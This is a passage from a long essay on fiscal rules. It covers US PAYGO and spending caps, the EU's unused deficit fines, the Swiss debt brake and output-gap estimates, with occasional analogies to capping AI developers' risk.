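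The Heritage Foundation's *The Results Are in on the 1990 Budget Agreement* (1991) argued that the new rules weakened the discipline of the old targets and would permit higher deficits. The 1993 deficit was indeed far above the $170 billion that CBO had projected after the deal. Heritage had identified a gap in the rules, since PAYGO covered only new laws. If health costs rose under an old law, the deficit could grow without Congress breaking the rule. However, the old targets had no better record of holding the deficit down.

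A more serious objection is that the 1990s made the rules easy to keep. The end of the Cold War allowed deep cuts in defence, and no recession began while the rules were working. Auerbach estimated how Congress usually responds to the economy and the budget balance, and found that conditions in these years called for only small policy changes. The actual changes also stayed closer to his predictions than they did before or afterwards, which suggests that the rules restrained Congress somewhat, though divided government might have produced the same restraint. Limiting decisions was probably the better design, but the 1990 rules never faced a test as hard as the one that ended the 1985 targets.

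### Estimated risk or new releases

The same choice arises for an AI risk budget. Suppose a regulator estimates the total yearly risk from all developers every August and compares it with a cap of 0.1 per cent. The estimate could jump to 0.3 per cent through no decision by any developer, perhaps because criminals had found a new way to misuse existing models. Developers would then have to remove two thirds of the risk at once, which might mean withdrawing systems that hospitals and banks rely on. The regulator would be in much the same position as Congress in 1990, and raising the cap would look like the responsible choice. A developer could also hold back a risky release until September so that it wasn't counted in that year's estimate.

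A pay-as-you-go rule would apply to releases instead. A developer that wanted to release a model adding 0.02 percentage points of risk would first have to withdraw or secure systems that account for as much. If it could not, one product would be late, and a regulator could plausibly enforce that. But the rule would miss any risk that grows after release, just as PAYGO missed rising costs under existing laws, so the total could exceed the cap even if every release complied. A regulator would still need the estimate of total risk to decide how strict the rule for new releases should be.

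### Clearing the scorecard, 1998 to 2026

The 1985 targets broke down when the deficit grew. The 1990 rules broke down after the federal government ran its first surplus in nearly thirty years, in 1998, and Congress lost interest in restraint. The 1990 act exempted emergencies but did not define them. Congress approved $78 billion of emergency spending in 1999 and 2000, compared with $52 billion, excluding the Gulf War, in the seven years to 1997. It then raised the 2001 cap on new discretionary funding by $99 billion. In *Extending the Budget Enforcement Act*, Crippen (2001), then CBO's director, thought the root of the problem was that most lawmakers did not support the levels of the caps.

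PAYGO ended in a similar way. Congress removed roughly $700 billion in costs from the scorecard for 2001 to 2006, most of it from the 2001 tax cut. In December 2002 Congress set all the remaining balances to zero and let the system lapse.

Congress has since revived both limits. It brought back caps on discretionary spending in 2011, and again for 2024 and 2025 (Congressional Budget Office, *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2025*). The 2011 law also created a separate automatic cut to mandatory programmes, which remains in effect and which Congress has repeatedly extended, now to 2032 (Office of Management and Budget, *OMB Report to the Congress on the BBEDCA 251A Sequestration*, 2025).

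PAYGO returned in 2010 with two scorecards, which average the cost of new laws over five and ten years. It has never led to a cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws between 2010 and 2025 that kept some or all of their effects off the scorecards, and five more measures that erased existing balances. Together they removed $17.07 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

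The largest of the five came in November 2025. That year's laws, chiefly a big tax cut, would add $2.6 trillion to deficits over five years, or $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard. The PAYGO law therefore required a cut of that size in 2026. So many programmes were exempt that officials could have cut at most about $200 billion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*. Congress set both scorecards to zero in the law that ended that autumn's government shutdown.

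The White House also disputed the count. The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) argues that the tax law saved $1.4 trillion, because a fair comparison would assume that earlier tax cuts, which were due to expire, had continued. A government that can choose the baseline can make the same law count as a saving instead of a cost.

PAYGO may still do some good by stopping bills before Congress considers them. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, in *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*, credits it with blocking many bills this way that would have added to the deficit. Such bills are hard to count, and Congress still passed the expensive ones it really wanted. In early 2026, another large spending law excluded its own costs from both scorecards (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

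## The EU's 3 per cent deficit limit and its unused fines, 1992 to 2019

Congress could loosen the American limits because the same legislators wrote, broke and enforced them. The countries that planned to share the euro tried to avoid this by putting their limits in a treaty and making each government answer to the others. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 obliged members of the European Union (EU) to avoid excessive deficits, and a protocol set the limits, which still apply, at 3 per cent of GDP for the yearly deficit and 60 per cent for the debt. *Ungebremste Staatsverschuldung* (König and Quitzau, 2026), a paper for a German free-market think tank, counts more than a hundred breaches of the deficit limit that had no consequences.

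Countries that share a currency have a common-pool problem, because part of the cost of one government's borrowing may fall on its neighbours, through pressure on the shared central bank or the need for a rescue. Dutzler and Hable add that lenders do less to discipline a government once it joins a currency union (*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, 2005). Germany in particular feared that countries would relax their budget discipline after qualifying for the euro. At its urging, governments agreed in 1997 on the Stability and Growth Pact, which added deadlines and a scale of penalties to the treaty.

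The deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP and the debt limit of 60 per cent are compatible only if the economy grows fast enough. If a country with a GDP of 100 and a debt of 60 borrows 3 more, its debt stays at 60 per cent of GDP only if GDP grows to 105. If a government runs the same deficit every year, its debt eventually settles at b(1 + g)/g, where b is the deficit as a share of GDP and g is the growth rate before adjusting for inflation. With a deficit of 3 per cent, that gives a debt of 63 per cent of GDP if growth is 5 per cent, and 103 per cent if growth is 3 per cent. Jonung and Debrun (2020), in *Under Threat*, point out that many rich countries now grow much more slowly than 5 per cent. A government could therefore obey the deficit limit forever and still end up far above the debt limit, and the Pact's original penalties applied only to the deficit.

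### From report to fine

The treaty set out a series of steps, called the excessive deficit procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes each step, and the Council, which for this purpose consists of the member countries' finance ministers, votes on it. These were the original voting rules:

| Step | Who decides | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a possible excessive deficit | The Commission | No vote by governments |
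| Finding that the deficit is excessive | All finance ministers | Qualified majority |
| Recommendation to correct it | All ministers except the accused country's | Two thirds |
| Finding that the country has not acted | All ministers except the accused country's | Two thirds |
| Formal notice to take particular measures | Euro-country ministers except the accused country's | Two thirds |
| Deposit, and later a fine | Euro-country ministers except the accused country's | Two thirds |

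Larger countries had more votes, and a qualified majority was a large majority of these votes. The accused government lost its vote only after the second step, so it could help decide whether its own deficit was excessive.

*Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997) allowed ten months between a country reporting its figures and the penalty. The country would first have to make an interest-free deposit of 0.2 per cent of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which its deficit exceeded the limit. A country with a 4 per cent deficit would deposit 0.3 per cent of GDP. No single deposit could exceed 0.5 per cent. If the deficit was still excessive two years later, the deposit would normally become a fine. The money would go to the euro countries without excessive deficits, which gave their ministers a small financial reason to vote for a fine.

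The escape clause was narrow. As a rule, the Commission would excuse a deficit caused by a recession only if GDP had fallen by at least 2 per cent in a year. Jean-Claude Juncker, then prime minister of Luxembourg, signed the regulation as president of the Council.

### France and Germany, November 2003

The Commission opened a case against Germany in November 2002 and one against France in April 2003. Ministers found both deficits excessive. They gave Germany until May 2003 to act and France until October, and told France to get its deficit below the limit by 2004. The Commission at first accepted Germany's measures, but by the autumn it had decided they were inadequate and that France had taken no effective action. It recommended formal notices to both countries, with a new deadline of 2005.

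The French case was ready first, but on 3 November the euro-country ministers postponed it until the 25th, by when they expected the German case to be ready too. Only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland objected, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). Ministers would therefore consider the two cases together, and France and Germany would each vote on the other's.

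On 25 November Belgium, Greece, Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland voted for the notices. Under the weights then in force they had 30 of the 60 votes, 10 short of the 40 a notice required. France and Germany had ten votes each. If each had voted for the notice against the other, both notices would have received exactly 40. (Another vote that day, on whether the two countries had failed to act, got 37 of 77 votes, with 52 required.) Dutzler and Hable attribute the result to mutual support between the accused countries and others that expected to run excessive deficits themselves.

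The ministers then adopted "conclusions", which the treaty did not provide for. These put both cases on hold as long as France and Germany kept promises they had made themselves. The conclusions differed little from the Commission's plan. The deadline was still 2005, and the planned cut in the deficit for 2004, adjusted for the business cycle, fell from 1 to 0.8 per cent of GDP for France and from 0.8 to 0.6 per cent for Germany. Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland voted against. They had 20 votes, one fewer than they needed to block the conclusions, because Belgium and Greece had changed sides.

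So the ministers largely agreed with the Commission about how fast the deficits should fall. According to Dutzler and Hable, they objected to a notice mainly because it was the last step before sanctions. The European Central Bank had thought that even the Commission's plan stretched the rules to the limit, and it warned of "serious dangers" in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*.

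The Commission sued, and in July 2004 it partly won. In *Commission v Council* (2004), the European Court of Justice annulled the conclusions because ministers could not invent their own procedure or change their earlier recommendations without a Commission proposal. But the court refused to annul the failure to adopt the notices, reasoning that when a vote falls short of the required majority, the Council has made no decision to annul. It left open whether ministers could ever have a duty to act.

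The judgment therefore stopped ministers from formally suspending a case but allowed them to stall it by not voting for the next step. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines. The day after the ruling, the Commission put off any new recommendations on the two countries until the autumn (King 2004, *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*).

In 2005 governments rewrote the Pact. Any fall in GDP, or a long period of very low growth, could now count as a severe downturn. Ministers had sixteen months to impose a penalty, up from ten. They could also extend a country's deadline if it had taken the recommended action but its economy had then done worse than expected. This last change was reasonable, since a government cannot control a recession, but it legalised much of what ministers had tried to do for France and Germany in 2003.

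### Reversing the vote

After the euro area's debt crisis began, the EU tried to make fines almost automatic. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011) set a standard fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP for a euro country that the Council found had taken no effective action on its deficit. The Commission had twenty days after that finding to recommend a fine. Under a procedure called reverse majority voting, the fine would then take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days.

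In 2003, supporters of the notices had 30 of the 60 votes, and the ordinary rule required 40. Under a reverse rule, the notices would have passed unless opponents gathered 40 votes, and they had at most 30.

However, the 2011 regulation applied reverse voting only to the penalty. Ministers still had to decide by an ordinary vote that a country had failed to act, although 25 countries agreed in a separate treaty to use reverse voting at an earlier stage as well, according to EU Monitor. The regulation also allowed the Commission to recommend a smaller fine or none, either because of exceptional economic circumstances or because the country had made a reasoned request. Reverse voting would then protect that recommendation too, so ministers would find it just as hard to insist on a fine as to prevent one.

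### Spain and Portugal, 2016

Spain had been in the procedure since April 2009, when ministers told it to correct its deficit by 2012. They later extended the deadline to 2013, then 2014, then 2016. In 2015 Spain ran a deficit of 5.1 per cent of GDP against a target of 4.2. Portugal, which had received two extensions, ran a deficit of 4.4 per cent against a target of 2.5. On 12 July 2016 the ministers found that neither country had taken effective action, which obliged the Commission to recommend fines.

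The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2016) put Spain's standard fine at €2.16 billion. It found no exceptional circumstances, since the Spanish economy had grown by 3.2 per cent in 2015. Ministers had asked Spain for savings worth 3 per cent of GDP over three years, and by one of the measures they used, it had made none. The decision nevertheless cancelled the fine, as Spain had requested. It cited the country's earlier reforms, its promises of further savings and the "challenging economic environment", even though it had not found the economic circumstances exceptional.

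The wording came almost entirely from the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Implementing Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2016). The Commission could have chosen a token fine, and many people had expected one. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, said the public would not have understood "even symbolic" sanctions at a time of widespread doubt about Europe (The Local, 2016). Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier.

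Reverse voting then made the fines harder to impose. To overturn the Commission's recommendation, most euro countries would have had to support penalties, according to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*, and the minister chairing the Council said there was no appetite for it. Portugal got until the end of 2016 to correct its deficit, and Spain until 2018.

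Ministers had reasons to give Spain and Portugal more time, but those reasons do not explain why a government that had made none of the required savings should pay no fine. When ministers cancelled the fines, the Commission expected Portugal's deficit to fall below 3 per cent that year. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016) records the ministers' view that forcing Spain to comply within one extra year would have hurt its growth too much. Both countries had left the procedure by the middle of 2019.

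### France, Italy and the exceptions

By 2016 Juncker, who had signed the Pact's timetable for penalties, was president of the Commission, which proposed those penalties. That May he told French television that the Commission had given France leeway on its deficit "because it is France". His defenders could say that he was describing the politics honestly, but smaller countries could fairly conclude that the rules were stricter for them.

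In 2018 Italy's new government planned a larger deficit than its predecessor had promised. In October the Commission rejected the draft budget, the first time it had rejected any country's, and then said that a case based on Italy's debt was justified. Italy reduced its planned deficit in December, and the Commission did not open a case. After similar bargaining in 2019, the Commission dropped the proposed case that July when Italy promised further savings. The procedure had some effect, because Italy changed its budget. But the two sides were negotiating over whether to open a case, and a fine was still many steps away.

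The EU did fine two countries, but for misreporting their figures rather than for their deficits. The Council fined Spain in 2015 over health spending that the region of Valencia had left out of its accounts, and Austria in 2018 over the debts of the province of Salzburg. The 2011 regulation allows a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misreporting deficit or debt figures, deliberately or through serious negligence, and both fines were far below that maximum.

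Reverse voting did not apply to these fines, since the regulation requires ministers to approve them by an ordinary vote. So the voting rule can't be the main reason deficits went unpunished. Misreporting is easier to punish because it is a question of fact about the past, and no minister has to argue that another country should have spent less on pensions or schools. In both cases, much of the blame also lay with a regional authority. And every government depends on the others' figures being accurate, while few expect to falsify their own.

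### Why governments did not punish each other

A finance minister who votes for a fine today may face one in a few years. All members share the benefit of discipline, but the accused government will resent those who voted against it, and they will need its support on trade, farming or migration. Punishing a breach therefore has the same common-pool problem as the borrowing itself. This explanation fits the votes of France and Germany in 2003 well, but it fits some of the others less well. The Netherlands and Greece both voted for the notices, and in 2004 ministers found that both had excessive deficits.

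A fine also adds to the deficit it is meant to correct. Spain's standard fine would have raised its deficit from 5.1 per cent to 5.3 per cent. Once a country has broken the limit, a fine does immediate harm and its only benefit is to deter others later, which is another case of time inconsistency. Jonung and Debrun argue that fines on governments lack credibility for this reason. The problem was much smaller than with the American cuts of 1990, which would have taken a third of many programmes' money. A token fine would have had almost no effect on Spain's budget, and the Commission rejected that as well.

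A country's size also matters. The EU can do little without France or Germany, so the Commission and the other governments have good reason to avoid a long quarrel with either. Portugal is small and also paid nothing, most likely because earlier leniency towards large countries had made it very hard to justify punishing a small one. König and Quitzau similarly think that the events of 2003 encouraged other governments to break the rules.

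### Judging a rule by its reputation

Jonung and Debrun think unpaid fines are the wrong test of a fiscal rule. In their model, a politician who lets debt, d, rise above the best level, d*, faces a penalty of ψ(d − d*), where ψ measures how strictly the rule is enforced. If the rule always gave the right d*, some value of ψ would exactly cancel the temptation to borrow too much. But real rules are sometimes wrong, for instance in an unusual recession, and strict enforcement then forces harmful cuts. The best ψ is therefore lower, and some breaches should go unpunished.

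They also argue that a fiscal rule cannot be simple, flexible and enforceable all at once. A ban on deficits is simple and enforceable, but it requires cuts in a recession. A rule that allows for recessions and can still be enforced with fines needs a precise definition of every exception. The Pact took this second approach, and each reform added definitions, exceptions and estimates, including those of the output gap. By the 2010s even specialists needed long official manuals to tell whether a country had complied.

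Jonung and Debrun would give up enforceability in favour of a short formula that indicates what a government's budget balance should be, with no fines for missing it. They model it on the Taylor rule, which economists use to judge a central bank's interest rates although no bank has to follow it. Independent fiscal councils would publicly criticise governments that strayed too far, and voters and lenders would be left to penalise those governments. As evidence that reputation matters, Jonung and Debrun cite research showing that governments pay higher interest, relative to safer borrowers, when they enter the excessive deficit procedure.

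That evidence is suggestive, but lenders may be reacting to the deficit rather than the procedure. Italy's borrowing costs rose during its dispute with the Commission in 2018, which probably influenced its government more than the remote prospect of a fine. But its spending plans alone could have worried lenders. König and Quitzau add that the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds have weakened market discipline. Jonung and Debrun concede that a formal procedure can help reputation work, because a government that lets a case begin reveals something about its priorities. They recommend their alternative mainly for countries where enforcement has already failed. They are persuasive on that narrower point, since the record since 2003 gives little reason to think that another set of fines would have worked better.

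### AI developers as each other's judges

Suppose five AI developers share a risk budget and vote on penalties for any company that exceeds its allowance. The accused company does not vote, and a penalty needs two thirds of the other four votes, which means three. If two companies have exceeded their allowances, each can vote to protect the other and needs only one more ally to block a penalty. Under reverse voting, where a penalty stands unless two thirds vote against it, each would need two more. But an outside regulator that proposes the penalties, as the Commission did, can still choose not to propose any, and a company whose models the government relies on for much of its own work would be well placed to ask for that. A treaty under which governments judged one another's AI companies would have the same weakness.

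The fines on Spain and Austria suggest that regulators could start by punishing misreporting. Because a company's risk can only be estimated, a regulator might hesitate to punish it for taking too much, but might still punish it for hiding a failed safety test. Regulators would need accurate reports to enforce a cap on total risk, although the reports alone would not keep risk under the cap.

Concern for reputation would probably restrain AI developers less than it restrains governments that borrow. Lenders watch a government's deficit because they lose money if it defaults. Investors in an AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and they would profit if the company released a powerful system before its rivals. News that the company had exceeded its risk allowance might even raise its share price, unless customers, insurers or governments had their own reasons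 to avoid it.

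## The Swiss debt brake and its compensation account, from 2003

Switzerland is outside the EU, so no other government votes on whether its deficit is too high. Its debt brake, a constitutional rule that caps federal borrowing after adjusting for the business cycle, works only if the Swiss parliament respects a limit on its own budget. Parliament has mostly done so since 2003. A compensation account records past overshoots and undershoots of the limit, and parliament has to make up the shortfall if the balance falls too far below zero.

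The brake was a response to the 1990s, when a property crash and years of weak growth led to large deficits and federal debt nearly tripled. In December 2001 about 85 per cent of voters approved the new rule. Because it is in the constitution, removing it would require another referendum, won by a majority of both voters and cantons.

### A ceiling on spending

Like the American caps of 1990, the brake limits spending and not the deficit. The details are in an ordinary law, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über den eidgenössischen Finanzhaushalt* (2005). (The Bundesversammlung is the Swiss parliament.) The ceiling for each year's budget is

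G = R × Y\* / Y

where R is expected revenue, Y\* is the trend level of output and Y is the output expected that year, both after removing inflation. The ratio Y\*/Y is the cyclical factor.

Suppose a recession takes output 2 per cent below trend and revenue also falls by 2 per cent. The factor rises to about 1.02 and offsets the fall in revenue, so the spending ceiling hardly moves and the government can run a deficit. In a boom the factor falls below 1, and the government has to run a surplus. For 2027, the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) gives a factor of 1.007, which allows a deficit of 653 million francs. The government's draft budget would use 469 million of it.

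The ceiling covers investment as well as salaries and pensions. The Swiss therefore avoid most of the arguments over the definition of investment that troubled the German and British golden rules, but the ceiling gives investment no protection.

### How the compensation account works

After the year ends, officials recalculate the ceiling using actual revenue. If the government spent more than this corrected ceiling, they debit the difference to the compensation account, and if it spent less, they credit it. Parliament must work off a deficit in the account over several years by setting lower ceilings. There is no fixed deadline unless the deficit exceeds 6 per cent of the past year's spending, in which case Parliament has three years to remove the excess. Parliament must also vote on the government's savings laws in the same session it receives them, and it cannot reduce the total amount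 saved.

Here is an example with invented figures, in billions of francs:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical factor | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Expected revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Ceiling from the formula | 100 | 102 | 101 | 102.9 |
| Actual revenue | 98 | 95 | 100 | 107 |
| Corrected ceiling | 98 | 96.9 | 101 | 104.9 |
| Actual spending | 100 | 102 | 100 | 102.9 |
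| Entry in the account | −2.0 | −5.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Balance of the account | −2.0 | −7.1 | −6.1 | −4.1 |

In the first year the government spends exactly what it planned, but revenue is 2 billion lower than expected, so the account starts with a shortfall of 2 billion. In the second year there is a recession and a larger forecasting error. The deficit is 7 billion, of which the formula allows 1.9 billion for the recession, and the other 5.1 billion is charged to the account. The account's shortfall is now 7.1 billion, which is 0.98 billion over the limit of 6 per cent of that year's spending, or 6.12 billion. Parliament has three years to remove the excess, and does so at once by setting the third year's ceiling 1 billion below the formula. In the fourth year there is a boom, revenue is 2 billion higher than expected, and nearly all of the extra goes towards clearing the account.

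Unlike Congress under the 1985 act, the Swiss government gains only time from an optimistic forecast, because the error turns up in the account a year later. Moving a payment from October to September, as the Pentagon did in 1989, would change which year's entry it affected but not the balance. (An AI risk budget could carry overshoots forward in a similar way.)

Switzerland has hardly needed the strict part of the mechanism, however. The account was 20.0 billion francs in credit at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Finance Administration. The Swiss record is therefore good evidence that the account discourages small overshoots, but little evidence of whether parliament would make deep cuts to clear a large one.

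### Extraordinary spending

The brake has an escape clause. Parliament can raise the ceiling for exceptional developments that the federal government cannot control, for accounting changes, or for payments that bunch together in one year. The extra spending must be at least 0.5 per cent of the ceiling, recently about 400 million francs, so small overruns do not qualify. A majority of all members of each chamber must approve the increase, which means 101 of 200 in the National Council, the lower house, and 24 of 46 in the Council of States, the upper house. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

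At first parliament never had to pay back extraordinary spending, which left a large gap in the debt brake. In 2010 it closed the gap with a separate amortisation account. Officials debit extraordinary spending to this account and credit it with extraordinary revenue, such as income from selling licences. Parliament must clear any deficit in the account within six years by lowering the ordinary spending ceiling. But the six-year period restarts if the deficit grows by more than 0.5 per cent of the ceiling, and parliament can extend it in special cases. The duty to repay also pauses while the compensation account is in deficit.

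### The pandemic and the longer deadline

Federal debt rose for the first two years of the brake and then fell, from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to about 97 billion in 2019. As a share of GDP, it fell by nearly half. The pandemic reversed most of the decline in franc terms. By 2023 the debt was back up to 127 billion, according to Swissinfo's *extraordinary Swiss spending meets the Debt Brake*, and the amortisation account had a deficit of 27.2 billion.

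Repaying that in six years would have taken about 4.5 billion a year, more than 5 per cent of federal spending. In September 2022 parliament moved the deadline to 2035 and allowed a further extension to 2039 if events outside the government's control require it. It also directed surpluses in the ordinary budget to the amortisation account, unless the compensation account is in deficit.

The Swiss borrowing was an orderly use of the escape clause, and the longer deadline was a real but fairly modest loosening of the rule. Parliament had set a six-year deadline in calmer times and gave it up when it became expensive, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. This could be called a breach, but the law already allowed extensions, and few events fit the description of an uncontrollable development better than a pandemic. Parliament also kept the whole pandemic deficit on the books, although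 setting the compensation account's credit against it would have left only about 7 billion to repay. The US Congress, by contrast, set its PAYGO balances to zero.

Repayment has been slow so far. In 2024 the ordinary budget had a surplus of 1.3 billion francs, but further extraordinary spending used up 0.9 billion of it, so the deficit in the account shrank by only 0.4 billion. Clearing the rest by 2035 would take about 2.4 billion a year. Part of the extraordinary spending was for refugees from Ukraine. The government still planned to treat 470 million francs of these costs as extraordinary in 2026, although they were hardly unforeseen by the fifth year of the war. From 2027 they move into the ordinary budget. The government then expects no extraordinary spending for the first time in seven years, but parliament may well need the extension to 2039.

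### Spending less than the rule allows

The law requires a budget that balances over time, which would keep debt roughly stable in francs. But debt fell by more than a fifth before the pandemic, largely because the government habitually spends less than the ceiling. Ministries may not spend more than parliament approves, and they often spend less. The 2024 budget was supposed to use the ceiling in full, but spending ended 1.3 billion francs below it.

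The Swiss government cannot plan to underspend in one year and spend the difference in another, because a credit in the compensation account only offsets later overshoots. Alliance Sud, a development organisation, objects that the rules forced the government to pay down debt in the 2000s and 2010s instead of saving for leaner years. Wehrli (2026), in *«Wir sparen an der Zukunft»*, blames rigid application of the brake for cuts to education, climate protection and public transport in a country with very low debt.

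Avenir Suisse (2024), a free-market think tank, replies that the federal investment rate has been stable over the long term and that federal spending per head is about 20 per cent higher in real terms than in 2003. It also estimates that without the brake the government would pay over 4 billion francs more in interest each year, though this depends on how much it would have borrowed.

The figures on investment and spending are enough to reject the charge that the brake has starved the state, but not the narrower complaint that it is tighter than voters were told. Some of the underspending is in investment. In 2024 the government planned to invest 12.4 billion francs, including through separate funds, but invested 10.9 billion. Slow building projects may explain much of the shortfall, and a higher ceiling wouldn't speed them up. But parliament could let the government use part of the accumulated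 credit for delayed projects without giving up the goal of a balanced budget.

### Savings and an army fund in 2026

In 2024 the government forecast deficits of about 2.5 billion francs a year from 2027, even after allowing for the business cycle (*Bundesgesetz über das Entlastungspaket 2027*, from the finance ministry, EFD). The Bundesrat, the seven-member federal cabinet, proposed a package of savings and saw the alternative as a tax increase worth about one percentage point of value-added tax (VAT). Parliament shrank the package but still approved savings of 1.4 billion francs for 2027 and 1.9 billion for each of the next two years (Wehrli). The brake worked here as its designers intended, since politicians made unpopular choices before the forecast deficits arrived.

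Army funding has put the debt brake under more strain. In March 2026 the defence ministry proposed raising VAT by 0.8 percentage points for ten years to pay for a special armaments fund, which would sit outside the ordinary budget and could borrow on its own authority (VBS's *Bundesbeschluss über die Finanzierung von Rüstungsausgaben der Armee* (2026)). The cabinet lowered the proposed increase to 0.5 points in June after criticism (Swissinfo's *Swiss government proposes 0.5% VAT hike to finance defence spending* (2026)). The business federation economiesuisse accepted the smaller increase on condition that the fund strictly obeyed the debt brake (economiesuisse's *Verteidigungsfähigkeit ist ein wichtiger Standortfaktor* (2026)).

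Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, has called the brake her "best friend". Lercher's *Hauptsache keine Steuern* (2026) reports that in August her own party, the FDP, wanted to give the army budget priority over the brake, which the federal authorities considered unlawful. By September there was also a proposal to declare the whole fund, then 24 billion francs, extraordinary spending (Bilanz's *Streit um Schuldenbremse* (2026)). Russia's invasion of Ukraine was outside Swiss control, but governments plan weapons programmes that last a decade or more. Declaring the fund extraordinary would also mean repaying 4 billion francs a year under the normal six-year deadline, on top of the pandemic deficit.

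By 1 December both chambers had backed a smaller VAT increase of 0.2 percentage points. According to *Armeefinanzierung* (Ballmer, 2026), the upper house's plan would keep the increase for 18 years, let the fund borrow up to 12 billion francs and also give the fund ordinary surpluses. Those surpluses now help repay the pandemic deficit, so the plan would probably delay that repayment.

Voters still have to approve the tax, probably in 2028, and they rejected another VAT increase two days before the lower house's vote (*Nationalrat will für Rüstungsausgaben Mehrwertsteuer erhöhen* (2026)). The lower house wanted the fund to wait for their approval. On 2 December the upper house voted by 28 to 15 to let the fund start before the popular vote, and to lower its maximum size by 800 million francs a year if voters refuse the tax. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, warned that borrowing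 before the revenue was secure would indirectly undo the debt brake (Moneycab's *Ständerat will Rüstungsfonds bei Nein zu Mehrwertsteuer kürzen* (2026)). She has a point, because if the fund borrows early and voters then reject the tax, the ordinary budget will most likely have to repay the debt.

### Why the brake has lasted

The brake may have survived for more than twenty years because it is popular as well as well designed. Beljean and Geier (2013), in *The Swiss Debt Brake*, cite polls in which the Swiss show broad and persistent support for prudent budgets, though both worked for the administration that runs the brake. Popular support matters more in Switzerland than elsewhere because parliament cannot repeal the rule without asking the voters. Parliament can change the deadlines, which are set in ordinary law, and it loosened the pandemic deadline. Constitutional status is not enough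 on its own, since Germany's 1969 rule had it too.

Low debt also helped, because it kept interest payments small. In 2024 all levels of Swiss government together owed about 25 per cent of GDP by the EU's definition, against 90 per cent in the euro area. Part of that gap results from the brake, but Switzerland already owed much less than most of Europe before the brake began.

Growth probably mattered more. Avenir Suisse attributes the rise in spending per head to tax revenue that grew faster than the economy. Parliament could obey the ceiling and still spend more almost every year, much as Congress could obey its 1990 rules during the boom that followed. The Swiss savings for 2027 come to less than 2 per cent of the federal budget. The brake has not yet operated through a decade of stagnant revenue like the one that led to its adoption.

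Switzerland's largest parties also govern together in a lasting coalition, so they have less reason to borrow before rivals take over, the motive in Alesina and Tabellini's model. But neither the coalition nor low debt can explain why borrowing changed after 2003, because Switzerland had both in the 1990s, when debt nearly tripled. The brake and faster growth are more plausible explanations, and a statistical comparison with similar countries suggests that the brake lowered debt.

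The coalition parties do not always agree on a budget. On 3 December 2026 the lower house rejected the 2027 budget by 113 votes to 65. The left objected that its cuts went too far, and the right-wing Swiss People's Party objected that they did not go far enough (Le News' *Swiss parliament rejects 2027 federal budget, but shutdown unlikely* (2026)). The upper house was due to vote next, and the lower house could reconsider on 14 December. A similar alliance rejected the budget in 2016, but it passed after most People's Party members abstained. This time the Social Democrats had asked for 130 million francs of extra spending and obtained 360,000. The draft budget was 185 million francs below the ceiling, so parliament could have granted the whole request without breaking the debt brake rule.

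## Rules that depend on an estimated output gap, 2005 to 2019

The Swiss ceiling depends on trend output, which officials have to estimate because nobody can observe it. The EU took on the same difficulty in 2005, when governments rewrote the Stability and Growth Pact after the dispute over France and Germany. The revised pact's main measure of a country's budget was the structural balance, which is the balance after removing the estimated effect of the business cycle and one-off items. Germany later used the EU's method for its own debt brake.

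Governments had good reason to move away from limits on the plain deficit. Take a country whose structural deficit, the deficit it would run in an ordinary year, stays at 2.5 per cent of GDP. In a recession that leaves output 3 per cent below normal, tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment benefits rises, so the plain deficit grows to about 4 per cent. A limit of 3 per cent then requires savings of 1 per cent of GDP, which would deepen the recession. In a boom of the same size, the plain deficit shrinks to about 1 per cent, and the limit allows 2 per cent of GDP in extra spending or tax cuts that the economy doesn't need.

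Heimberger and Kapeller (2016), in *The performativity of potential output*, set out the formula that the European Commission uses:

SB = FB − ε × OG − OE

SB is the structural balance, FB the actual balance, OG the output gap and OE one-off items, such as the cost of rescuing a bank. The sensitivity ε measures how much the budget balance improves, in percentage points of GDP, when output rises by 1 per cent relative to potential. It is about one half in a typical EU country.

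The Fiscal Compact, a treaty of 2012, limits the structural deficit to 0.5 per cent of GDP. Suppose a government meets that limit exactly, and the Commission then lowers its estimate of potential output by two points:

| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 97 | 97 |
| Potential output | 100 | 98 |
| Output gap | −3.0% | −1.0% |
| Actual balance | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Part due to the cycle | −1.5% | −0.5% |
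| Structural balance | −0.5% | −1.5% |

The revision puts the government 1 per cent of GDP over the limit, although it has not changed any tax or spending programme. Under the Pact, a country short of its target was normally expected to improve its structural balance by 0.5 per cent of GDP a year, so correcting the excess would take two years.

### How a slump lowers estimated potential

In 1999 a working group began comparing methods of estimating the output gap, and finance ministers adopted a new one in July 2002, according to the Economic Policy Committee's *EPC Report on Potential Output and Output Gaps* (2004). The old method, which simply smoothed the GDP figures, had made budgets look too healthy during booms, so ministers asked for a more cautious replacement, according to *The production function methodology for calculating potential growth rates and output gaps* by the Commission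 economists D'Auria, Denis and colleagues (2010).

The new method builds up potential output from its ingredients:

potential output = L^0.65 × K^0.35 × A

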